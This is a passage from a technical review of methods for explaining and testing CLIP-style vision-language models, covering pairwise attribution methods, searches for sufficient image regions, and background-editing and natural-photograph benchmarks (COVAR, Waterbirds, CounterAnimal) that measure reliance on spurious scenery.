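The 2.1 million scores carry less information than the same number of independent scores would, because each masked image appears in 590 of them. In the worst case under the error bound proven by Baniecki and colleagues, the estimate of the squared error is only as precise as one from about 500 independently masked pairs.

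Thies and colleagues reduce the computation further with ProxySHAP, which trains decision trees to predict the masked scores and calculates the interactions exactly from the trees. They tested it on 200 captioned COCO photographs with two CLIP models, using 1,000 to 100,000 masked pairs per explanation. Its explanations were better than those from FIxLIP's own regression, as judged by deleting and inserting patches and words.

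### How well the approximation fits

To check the fit, Baniecki and colleagues compared each method's predicted ranking of masked image–text pairs with the ranking by CLIP's actual scores. For older attribution methods, the rank correlation was only about 0.5. FIxLIP did better, which is unsurprising because it is fitted directly to masked scores, while a method like Grad-ECLIP uses no masked images. FIxLIP fitted on lightly masked inputs ($p=0.7$) also did much better on heavily masked ones ($p=0.3$) than FIxLIP fitted at $p=0.3$ did on lightly masked ones.

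Two choices limit what the good fit shows. For the CLIP tests, Baniecki and colleagues selected the 1,000 COCO pairs with the highest similarity scores, so the fit may be worse for pictures that CLIP matches poorly, which matter in a study of errors. The good fit also applies to pictures with flat-coloured patches, and even at $p=0.7$ about 15 of the 49 patches are blank on average. If the blank patches themselves change CLIP's score, FIxLIP's explanation includes that change too.

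Modeling interactions only between pairs also causes errors. In the example with three ducks, the true score is 0.3 whether one, two or three ducks are visible. The best fit at $p=0.5$ gives 0.275 for one duck, 0.325 for two and 0.275 for three, so the third duck wrongly appears to lower the score. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In one photograph, they suspect a three-way interaction between the word "town" and two patches that each show part of the same word on a sign.

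In one example, the caption mentions a doll, and the strongest interaction links the token "doll" to a patch where the word "dollar" is printed. The patch is incidental, and an ordinary heatmap could show that it matters, but not that it matters for "doll". Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the model is right for the wrong reasons. Painting over the lettering and scoring the picture again would test this.

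### Linking words and regions with gradients

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, also attribute the score to pairs of words and regions, but use gradients instead of masks. Baniecki and colleagues call this method XCLIP. Let $a$ be the image, $b$ the caption, $r_a$ a black image and $r_b$ an empty text made of padding tokens. The derivation starts from

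$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

which is the interaction formula again, with the whole image and the whole caption as the two players. Moeller and colleagues divide this quantity among pairs of features. The share of image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\right)(b-r_b)_j$$

Here $J^a_{ki}$ measures how strongly entry $k$ of the image vector responds to feature $i$, averaged over 50 steps from the blank input to the real one, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the corresponding average for text feature $j$. CLIP's encoders are separate, so the two averages can be computed separately. Summing over the features at each position gives one number for each pair of patch and token.

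These numbers add up to the similarity score only if the blank inputs score about zero, and they may not. Suppose the photograph and caption score 0.30 together, the black image scores 0.18 with the caption, the photograph scores 0.20 with the empty text, and the two blanks score 0.22 with each other. The pairs then add up to 0.14, less than half of the similarity score.

Moeller and colleagues also compute the attributions from the second-to-last layer of each encoder. They acknowledge that, by that layer, the token at the duck's position may contain information about the water. XCLIP also has no terms for pairs of patches, so if the duck and the water were each enough alone, it would probably divide the credit between them without showing that either could replace the other.

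The method is well suited to matching regions with words. Moeller and colleagues took COCO pictures containing at least two kinds of object, each appearing once, and compared the words for each object with human-drawn boxes around both. The attribution between an object's words and its own box was positive in 97.1 percent of cases, while the attribution between its words and the other object's box was negative in 65.6 percent. In a caption about a dog and a frisbee, both objects are core to the caption, but the dog is incidental to the word "frisbee" and would usually have a negative attribution with it.

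In the remaining third or so, the other object's attribution was not negative. Moeller and colleagues often saw positive values in scenes such as tennis courts, bathrooms and kitchens, where certain objects usually appear together. They also categorized failures, which were cases where less than a fifth of an object's attribution fell inside its box. There were about 200 such image–caption pairs for each of three models, and scenes with correlated objects accounted for about half of them in every model. This is consistent with the concern that CLIP's training gives it little reason to tell such objects apart, but the share of failures doesn't measure how often CLIP confuses them overall.

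Moeller and colleagues also tested the attributions by replacing words, which keeps the caption natural and leaves no grey rectangle in the image. In each of 100 COCO captions, they replaced the name of one object with a plausible wrong one. As expected, the similarity score fell in 95.2 percent of the pairs, and so did the attribution between the replaced word and the original object's box. In a larger set of automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1 percent of pairs and the attribution in 74.1 percent.

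### Arrows and numbers in medical images

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on scientific images and their captions. The model's tokenizer splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Masking "dle" but not "sad" produces a meaningless caption, and scoring the fragments separately splits the credit for a single concept. Rymarski and colleagues use a grammar parser to group related words, then mask or keep each group as a whole.

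On 128 captions of fewer than ten words, the two best grouping methods reached a median rank correlation of nearly 0.9 with the true masked scores. On captions of more than 30 words, grouping again fitted better when the fit was adjusted for the number of coefficients. But grouping makes the task easier, because the method never has to predict the score of part of a phrase. The version without grouping did slightly better in a deletion and insertion test on the long captions.

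The explanations linked the word "arrow" to a red arrow on a scan. That patch is core to "arrow", so the link is not spurious. But in a picture of an arrow pointing to a nodule, the arrow mattered more than the nodule for the words about the nodule. When Rymarski and colleagues turned a liver scan upside down, its similarity score fell from 0.46 to 0.31, and the explanation shifted from the organ to printed numbers.

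They conclude that BiomedCLIP often relies on annotations instead of disease. The examples make this plausible, and arrows are common in published medical images, but the conclusion rests on only a handful of pictures. Erasing the arrow from many scans and measuring the score again would provide much stronger evidence. The same explanations suggest that BiomedCLIP relies more on the position of a breast in the image than on the arrow to tell left from right.

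### Searching for regions that are enough

Another approach is to look for a small set of regions that is sufficient on its own, without averaging. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides an image into 49 patches and searches for minimal sufficient explanations. Each is a set of patches that keeps the model's confidence above a chosen fraction of its original value, and removing any patch from the set would drop the confidence below that threshold.

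Such searches show that redundancy is common. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched 5,000 ImageNet pictures with the threshold at 90 percent of the original confidence. About 30 percent of the pictures had more than one explanation, counting only explanations that shared at most one patch. The models were convolutional networks, so the share for CLIP may differ. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) repeats the approach with superpixels (irregular regions that the SLIC algorithm finds) and blurs the rest of the picture.

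For CLIP, it makes sense to apply the threshold to class probabilities instead of cosines. In the earlier example, the duck photograph had a cosine of 0.30 with "duck" and 0.27 with "goose". A set of patches could keep 90 percent of the duck cosine, or 0.27, and no longer favour "duck" over "goose".

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a set sufficient if it is enough to preserve the prediction, necessary if removing it destroys the prediction, and complete if it is both. A set can be sufficient without being necessary. In the duck and water example, the duck and the water are each sufficient, but only the two together are also necessary. A search that stops after finding the duck would miss the reliance on the water. One remedy is to search for a sufficient set among the incidental regions alone.

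Trying every set is impractical, so most methods build a set step by step. In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a greedy search that always adds the region that raises an objective the most. The objective is higher when the model is confident about the chosen regions, when those regions differ from one another and match the target, and when the remaining regions match the target poorly. They prove that the search reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the highest objective value possible for a set of the same size.

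The proof assumes that every added region contributes to the explanation and that the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Regions that work only in combination break the second assumption. Suppose the duck's head and body score 0.15 each and 0.30 together, while the water scores 0.20 alone and 0.21 with either of them. A greedy search for two regions picks the water first and ends at 0.21, missing the higher-scoring pair of head and body.

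Chen and colleagues also use the search on misclassified pictures, looking for regions that give the correct class the highest confidence. In one example, the search left out a dark background that had apparently caused the error. On pictures of birds, the highest confidence it reached was on average 81 percent above that of HSIC-Attribution, an earlier masking method. The search could help find errors caused by backgrounds, but because it tries thousands of masked pictures, it may also find an odd fragment that happens to resemble the class. A sensible control is to run the same search for a foil and see whether it succeeds as easily.

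### TRACE

TRACE, which Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, searches for a whole set of $k$ regions at once. If $f_y$ is the probability of class $y$, $x_S$ the picture with only the regions in $S$ visible and $x_{U\setminus S}$ the picture without them, it can use the scores

$$\mathrm{Suff}(S) = f_y(x_S), \qquad \mathrm{Necc}(S) = 1 - f_y(x_{U\setminus S})$$

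TRACE starts by drawing random sets of exactly $k$ regions and scoring them. It keeps the best sets, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeats. It returns the best set it has tried, though a better one may exist. Because it scores each set as a whole, it can find the duck's head and body even if neither scores well alone.

Gu and colleagues compared TRACE with the greedy search on ImageNet pictures divided into about 64 regions. They let TRACE choose the first regions and the greedy search rank the rest, then measured the average probability of the class as they restored the regions in that order. For pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, the average was 0.868, compared with 0.843 for the greedy search alone. For CLIP RN101, a convolutional model, it was 0.685, compared with 0.668. A simpler method from the same paper, which first tries pairs of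 larger regions, reached 0.704 on RN101.

On RN101, the combined search took only slightly fewer passes through the model than the greedy search alone, about 3,580 per picture compared with 4,080. Removing the regions it selected also lowered the predicted probability less. The probability averaged 0.072 as the regions were removed, compared with 0.046 for the greedy search. This is probably because the main experiments used only the sufficiency score in TRACE's part of the search. A set of regions can be enough to identify the duck and still leave plenty of evidence in the rest of the picture.

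### Reading the results

Interactions can show whether the water merely duplicates the evidence from the duck, and whether it supports the word "duck" or the word "lake", but they are much harder to read than a heatmap. For a ViT-B/16 model with 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens, a heatmap has 196 numbers, while FIxLIP has 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues therefore select one word or patch and draw only its interactions, or show the subset of tokens with the highest predicted score. They also note that the usability of such displays needs more study.

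To keep the calculation manageable on larger models, FIxLIP sometimes estimates individual values first and then measures interactions only among the 72 players with the largest values. This filter may discard redundant regions. If ten patches of water can all replace one another, each has an individual value close to zero, and the filter could remove them before FIxLIP measures the interactions that would reveal the redundancy.

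When the question concerns a few known regions, grouping the patches in advance is simpler. With the duck, the water and the sky as regions and "duck" and "lake" as words, there are five players and ten pairs. Eight masked images and four masked texts cover all 32 combinations, so 12 encodings give the exact values without sampling. Grouping would not show which part of the duck mattered, however, and a poorly drawn region would mix core and incidental patches.

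## Editing the background or the object

Masking the water behind a duck leaves a hole, which is rare in photographs. Editing replaces the water with other plausible content, such as a lawn, and keeps the same duck. The effect of the edit is the original image's score minus the edited image's score, $s(\text{duck, water}) - s(\text{duck, lawn})$.

When an edit replaces the background, the change in score depends on both the old background and the new one. Suppose water raises the duck score by 0.02 and a lawn lowers it by 0.01. Replacing the water with the lawn then lowers the score by 0.03. If a beach also raises the score by 0.02, replacing the water with the beach leaves the score unchanged, even though both backgrounds affect CLIP's score. Studies therefore usually try several backgrounds.

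### Waterbirds and ImageNet-9

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, the training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier trained on it could get 95 percent of the training pictures right from the background alone. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't train on these pictures, so if it relies on the background, it learned to do so from web data.

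Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) report an early test of CLIP on Waterbirds in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. They tested OpenAI's model and a version they trained themselves on 12 million captioned pictures.

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
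| CLIP trained on 12 million pictures | 80.2% | 48.1% | 38.8% | 71.7% |

The figures for OpenAI's CLIP are now mainly of historical interest because they don't come from its ordinary similarity score. Ranasinghe and colleagues compared individual locations in the image with lists of species names, ignored locations that best matched the word "background", and classified the bird from the rest. They report that the results vary substantially with the prompts.

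*Automated Background Swapping* (June 2026) reports 60.0 percent overall accuracy and 31.5 percent worst-group accuracy for zero-shot CLIP. The worst-group figure is somewhat below the 37 to 48 percent that Gandelsman and colleagues measured for three OpenCLIP models. The scoring methods differ too much to tell whether newer models rely on the background more than OpenAI's original did.

Worst-group accuracy also mixes reliance on the background with a general preference for one answer. A model that called 65 percent of landbirds "waterbird" on either background would have a worst-group accuracy of 35 percent or less without using the background. The accuracies for all four groups separate the two. In the second row of the table, a water background lowers accuracy on landbirds by 33 points, but the model also misclassifies 28 percent of landbirds on land backgrounds.

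*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which covers nine broad ImageNet classes and controls better for the effects of cutting and pasting. In its Mixed-Same set, each object appears on a background from another picture of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Both sets contain pasted objects, so damage from pasting should lower both accuracies about equally and largely cancel out in the gap.

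In *Noise or Signal*, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 22.0 points across ten classifiers. These classifiers were trained on ImageNet images with class labels, so the figures don't apply to CLIP, but the experimental design would work for any model.

### COVAR

COVAR, the largest of these experiments on CLIP-style models, uses an image generator instead of pasting. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, ranging from zebras to dishwashers. They used the image-editing model Emu2 to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a night cityscape. They then made 11 variants of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures: four smaller scales, two other viewpoints, two flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation. The complete set has 396,000 pictures.

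The zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points lower on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The large drop for the water ouzel makes sense, because CLIP had recognized this diving bird by the surrounding water in an unedited photograph.

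The 23.78 points overstate the effect of unfamiliar scenery if the editing itself makes objects harder to recognize. COVAR compares edited pictures with originals, whereas ImageNet-9 compares Mixed-Rand with other edited pictures. As a control, Emu2 could replace a swan's lake with another lake. COVAR's 20 backgrounds already include some familiar settings, such as a savanna for the zebras and an ocean for the sharks. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar settings among the edited pictures would give a better estimate of the scenery's effect than the overall average.

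Agarwal and colleagues also labelled an error background-driven if its CCI heatmap lay mainly on the background. For ViT-B/16, these made up 15.6 percent of errors on the new backgrounds, up from 9.1 percent on ImageNet. The rates must be shares of the errors, not of all pictures, because for many models the accuracy and the error rates add up to more than 100 percent. ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 52.2 percent on the new backgrounds, so it made background-driven errors on about 7.5 percent of those pictures.

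So background-driven errors can account for less than a third of the 23.78-point drop. Damage from the editing may explain part of the rest, and the loss of helpful background may explain another part. If water helped CLIP recognize the ouzel, removing it can lead CLIP to predict another bird, and the heatmap for that bird may still lie on the ouzel's body. The error would then not be labeled background-driven, even though the change of background caused it.

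Agarwal and colleagues also list the most common answers for some of the backgrounds. These were "vulture" and "airship" for the sky, and "water ouzel" and "hermit crab" for the rocky shore. All four are among the 33 classes, so some of those answers were probably correct. The answers for the railway track are more telling, because they include "bullet train" and "freight car", and COVAR contains no pictures of either.

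### Scale, viewpoint and position

The additional variants start from the pictures with new backgrounds, so their results are best compared with the first row of this table, which shows OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

| Edit | Accuracy | Share of errors that are background-driven |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| Horizontal flip | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Shift | 51.7% | 14.0% |
| Crop | 54.8% | 13.1% |
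| Rotation | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Vertical flip | 35.2% | 14.2% |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| Smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object halved the accuracy, but only shrinking the object raised the background-driven share by much. The same happened with the other models, and the share reached 50.7 percent for a ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B, a curated set of web images. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies more on the background when the object is small.

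This is plausible, but shrinking the object changes several things at once. Agarwal and colleagues used an image generator to extend the picture outwards by a factor of up to eight, keeping the object in the centre. If the canvas becomes four times as wide and CLIP still receives an image 224 pixels wide, an object that was 112 pixels wide shrinks to 28 pixels and covers about four patches instead of 49. CLIP then has much less detail about the object, so it would make more mistakes even if it used the background no more than before.

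A small object also leaves more of the picture as background, which affects the heatmap results. Suppose a heatmap is pure noise, marking 20 of 196 patches at random, and the error is labeled "object-driven" or "background-driven" according to which region has the higher IoU with the marked area. The label is "background-driven" about 60 percent of the time if the object covers 50 patches, and more than 99 percent of the time if it covers four. The measured shares are far below these levels, so the real heatmaps aren't pure noise. But if small, blurry objects produce noisy heatmaps more often, the background-driven share rises even if CLIP's use of the background doesn't.

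The viewpoint results show that low accuracy alone doesn't raise the background-driven share, but they don't show whether loss of detail does, because those edits don't systematically shrink the object. One could test this by reducing the object to 28 pixels, enlarging it to its original size and putting it back in the image. If the share rose as much as it does for small objects, loss of detail would be enough to explain the increase. Replacing the background behind the small object would test reliance on the background more directly, without a heatmap.

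The generator may also add something to the enlarged scene. In one example, CLIP recognizes an African elephant on a railway track but predicts "freight car" when the elephant is smaller. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the track. Such pictures are worth checking for trains, because if the generator had painted one, "freight car" would be a reasonable prediction.

### Patch size, training data and model size

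Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows 11 of them, with background-driven errors again given as a share of all errors.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven, new backgrounds | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven, smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
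| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
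| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 25.6% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 (384 pixels) | WebLI | 64.1% | 19.8% | 37.8% | 36.8% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. The results for the DataComp-1B and SigLIP 2 models support this, but those for OpenAI's models don't. OpenAI's model with 32-pixel patches had a slightly lower background-driven share than its model with 16-pixel patches in every set except the one with smaller objects. Large patches also make the heatmaps coarser. A 256-pixel-square image contains only 64 patches that are 32 pixels wide, so a patch that shows a small object usually shows some background too, and part of its heat falls on that background regardless of which region CLIP used.

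The evidence on training data is weaker than the paper's conclusion that data quality matters as much as model size. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B had a background-driven share 1.2 points lower than the one trained on LAION-2B, and 5.3 points lower with smaller objects. But OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which isn't in the table, had a share of 30.1 percent with smaller objects, almost the same as the DataComp-1B model's. A model trained on DataComp-1B also had the highest share of all.

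Model size had little effect on the background-driven share, which was between 16.4 and 17.8 percent on new backgrounds for the three LAION-2B models, despite their very different sizes. Larger models were more accurate, so they made fewer errors of every kind.

Reporting background-driven errors as a share of all errors can also make an accurate model look worse than it is. On new backgrounds, 19.8 percent of SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16's errors were background-driven, compared with 16.5 percent for SigLIP ViT-B/16. As a share of all pictures, however, background-driven errors made up 7.1 and 7.0 percent. SigLIP 2 made about as many of these errors as its predecessor and fewer of other kinds.

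### Painting out the object

The opposite edit removes the duck, fills the gap with more water, and scores the empty pond against "a photo of a duck". Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, provide a useful way to think about it. They split the similarity score into four parts:

$$s = s_{object} + s_{background} + s_{combination} + s_{rest}$$

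The combination term is the interaction between the object and the background. Replacing the background changes both the background term and the combination term. Removing the object leaves the background term. Peng and colleagues say this term can favour a class that isn't in the picture.

Suppose the duck scores 0.30 on water and 0.27 on a lawn, while the empty pond scores 0.19 and the empty lawn 0.17. Replacing the water with a lawn lowers the duck image's score by 0.03. The empty scenes differ by 0.02, so that much of the drop doesn't depend on the duck. The other 0.01 comes from the duck and water appearing together. The empty pond's score would prove little by itself, because unrelated images and texts often have positive cosines too.

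In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) painted the objects out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs and tested whether 35 models could name the missing object. The models include CLIP ViT-B/16 but no SigLIP model. Across six representative models, including CLIP, the top answer was the missing object's class in 13.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. CLIP did worse than many of the other models but better than chance.

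Of CLIP's wrong answers, 19.8 percent were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance. However, the models had to choose one of 1,000 classes even if none fitted, and some answers, such as "seashore" for a coast, described what was still visible. The results show that the scenery contains evidence about the object, but not how much that evidence matters when the object is present.

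Bersch and colleagues pasted other objects into 260 of the empty scenes, making 953,862 pictures. For each scene, they used the final-layer weights of ten ImageNet classifiers to rank the new objects' classes by similarity to the original object's class. Accuracy across the 35 models averaged 14.46 points lower for the 25 least similar classes than for the 25 most similar. CLIP showed the same trend.

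Pasting can't easily explain this decline, because the pictures at both ends contain pasted objects. After adjusting for the position and size of the objects and for the average difficulty of each object and background, Bersch and colleagues still found a decline of 9.93 points. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, they also adjusted for the jumps in brightness and colour at the objects' edges, which hardly changed the result.

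The decline depends on how similarity is measured. When Bersch and colleagues instead used CLIP's text vectors to rank classes by similarity, CLIP's accuracy still fell overall, but the accuracy of most other models recovered for the least similar classes. The decline is also an average over scenes. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise as the objects became less similar, although this analysis covered only five supervised models and not CLIP.

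### What an edit can change by accident

Pasting an object onto a new background preserves its pixels but can leave a visible seam, and a duck photographed in bright sun looks wrong against a night cityscape. A generator can blend the edges and adjust the light, but it may also alter the duck. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Emu2 to edit only the background and keep the subject intact. They write that this ensured only background pixels changed, but an instruction can't guarantee that.

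Forty-one participants rated how well the edits preserved the main object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5. This is good evidence that the objects stayed recognizable to people. However, the participants didn't rate seams, lighting or whether the scene was plausible, and small changes in texture that people overlook could still affect CLIP. Comparing the object's pixels before and after the edit would reveal such changes. Pasting the original object back would undo them, but could leave a seam.

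COVAR also includes impossible scenes, such as great white sharks in living rooms and dishwashers on clouds, because it combines every class with every background. CLIP may fail on these because it relies on the usual scenery, but it might also be reasonable to label a shark in a living room as a toy. Either way, these failures are weak evidence of how often CLIP would make mistakes on the photographs people actually take.

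Removing an object can also introduce errors. *OmniPaint* (2025) describes unwanted object-like structures in the filled area and proposes a score to detect them. A generator that has learned that ponds contain ducks may paint another duck, and the vision-language model's score for "duck" would then stay high because the image still contains one. Taghizadeh, Krumnack and Kühnberger (2026), in *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement*, found that a first round of editing left remnants of objects and visible boundaries, which further rounds reduced. Bersch and colleagues selected the area to remove by hand and repeated the removal where necessary, because automatic removal often left parts of the object or duplicated textures.

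Several precautions are fairly easy to take. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) enlarges the removal mask by 20 percent to avoid irregularities. When it inserts new objects, it also makes a control picture in which the generator redraws the original kind of object. Since the kind of object is the same, any change in the control's score must come from the editing or from the redrawn object's appearance.

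Making several versions of each edit also helps, because a single filling may be unusual. *Visual Jenga* (2025), which removes objects from a scene to work out which ones support others, scored 50 percent on a difficult test set with two fillings per object, 62.5 percent with eight and 65 percent with 16. For CLIP, one could average the score over the fillings. If three fillings of the space left by a duck score 0.19, 0.20 and 0.27, the average is 0.22, and the third filling is worth checking because it may contain another duck.

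Discarding bad edits requires more care. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) studies how the effect of a visual cue spreads through a classifier's layers. It excludes pairs of pictures if the edit failed to remove the cue, changed other content or left conspicuous traces. It also excludes pairs in which removing the cue barely lowers the class score. This last criterion suits the paper's question, but a study of how often a model relies on the background must keep those pairs, because they are the cases in which the model doesn't rely on it.

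Even an edit that looks clean is shaped by the program that made it. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (May 2026), Wen, Madinei and Eckstein removed 1,306 objects from 307 scenes and measured how much the descriptions by 19 generative vision-language models changed. The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on large, central and eye-catching objects, and less on whether a person was present. To check whether the editing program affected these results, they repeated all the removals with MAT, an older program that works differently from their main one, Nano Banana 2. The differences between models and people remained.

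The researchers also measured changes outside the removed area, because removing a television in one scene had also removed its pink glow from the wall. These changes were only weakly related to the object's size and couldn't explain why the models were more sensitive to size than people were. The models generate text and aren't CLIP-style, so the findings don't apply directly to similarity scores, but both checks would work for CLIP. Repeating part of COVAR with another editing program would show how much of the 23.78-point drop depends on Emu2.

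## Natural photographs in usual and unusual settings

Photographs of animals in unusual places avoid the problems of editing. A polar bear photographed on grass has no seam around it, the light on its fur matches the light on the ground, and the scene occurred, unlike COVAR's sharks in living rooms. But nobody can photograph the same bear in the same pose on both snow and grass, so every comparison involves different animals.

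### Splitting 45 animals by background

Wang and colleagues built such a test, CounterAnimal, to accompany their theorem about spurious features. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels or more than one kind of animal, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or too small. They then labeled the rest by background, using 14 labels such as snow, grass, sky and road, and left out any that were hard to label.

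Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model's accuracy to choose which backgrounds to compare. The model, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images, classified every photograph among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy became the easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became the hard group. The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

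For this model, accuracy on polar bears fell from 97.6 percent on snow to 70.9 percent on grass, and accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8 percent in the sky to 41.8 percent in trees. How much such a gap lowers overall accuracy depends on how often the harder setting occurs. If 95 percent of the polar bears in a photo collection are on snow and the rest are on grass, overall accuracy is about 96.3 percent, only 1.3 points lower than if all of them were on snow.

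Choosing groups by accuracy exaggerates the gap somewhat. If a model had a true accuracy of 60 percent for an animal on each of five backgrounds, with 100 photographs per background, chance alone would typically separate the best background from the worst by about 11 points, and the animal would easily pass the five-point threshold. The average gap of 30 points for the model used to choose the groups is too large to be mostly chance, but some of the 45 animals may have been included because of a few awkward photographs. For hyenas and beavers, some other CLIP models did better on the hard group.

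The gap also depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues selected the groups with a single prompt, "A photo of" followed by the class name. When they instead averaged the text vectors of 80 prompts, the gap for the model used to select the groups fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

### The choice of selecting model

Wang and colleagues found a gap for every CLIP model they discuss, and smaller gaps for most classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. They conclude that CLIP models share these spurious features and that ImageNet models are more robust to them. An earlier version, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, described the ImageNet models as more robust than CLIP without limiting the claim to the features in CounterAnimal.

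The narrower wording is correct because Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the selecting model. The last column of this table shows the gaps on that second version.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) | Gap when ResNet-50 selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 19.8 |
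| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The fairest comparison is between two ViT-B/16 models that both reach 85.0 percent accuracy on the easy photographs. One is a CLIP model trained on DFN-2B, a filtered web collection, and the other was trained on ImageNet labels. The CLIP model's gap is 4.4 points larger than the ImageNet model's when a CLIP model selects the backgrounds, and 3.8 points smaller when an ImageNet model selects them. On this evidence, neither kind of training is more robust in general. Wang and colleagues expected the reversal because web data and ImageNet contain different spurious features.

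The ImageNet models still have gaps of 10 to 15 points on photographs chosen to mislead CLIP. CLIP's gaps also stay large when the photographs are chosen using ResNet-50 instead. Both kinds of model may rely on some of the same backgrounds, or the chosen photographs may simply be harder to classify.

Model size appears to help. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the far larger ViT-bigG/14. But the larger model makes fewer errors on both kinds of photograph, and the error rates of both models grow by a factor of about 1.8, from 12.4 to 23.0 percent for the larger model and from 26.8 to 46.8 percent for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy on hard photographs with the accuracy predicted from its performance on easy ones, and report that larger models and better-filtered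 data still had an advantage. A larger training set alone did not help much.

### What else differs between the groups

Wang and colleagues checked whether hard backgrounds are rare in CLIP's training data by searching LAION-5B for each animal's name and counting the backgrounds among the top 100 results. The easy background was more common for about four fifths of the animals. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures on snow and one on grass. These counts support their explanation, but they aren't independent of CLIP if the search tool ranks images with a CLIP model.

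Two of the exceptions are the arctic fox and the ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. The count was 23 on snow and 26 on grass for the fox, and 13 and 15 for the ptarmigan. Yet the selecting model's accuracy was 41 points lower on grass for the fox and 29 points lower for the ptarmigan. Both animals are white in winter and largely brown in summer, so the animals photographed on grass probably look different from those on snow. CLIP could therefore make these errors without using the background.

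Pose also changes with the setting. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a flamingo in the water is usually standing, while one against the sky is flying. Pelicans and black storks have the same or similar pairs of settings. For whiptail lizards and dung beetles, the hard background is "human", which usually means someone is holding the animal.

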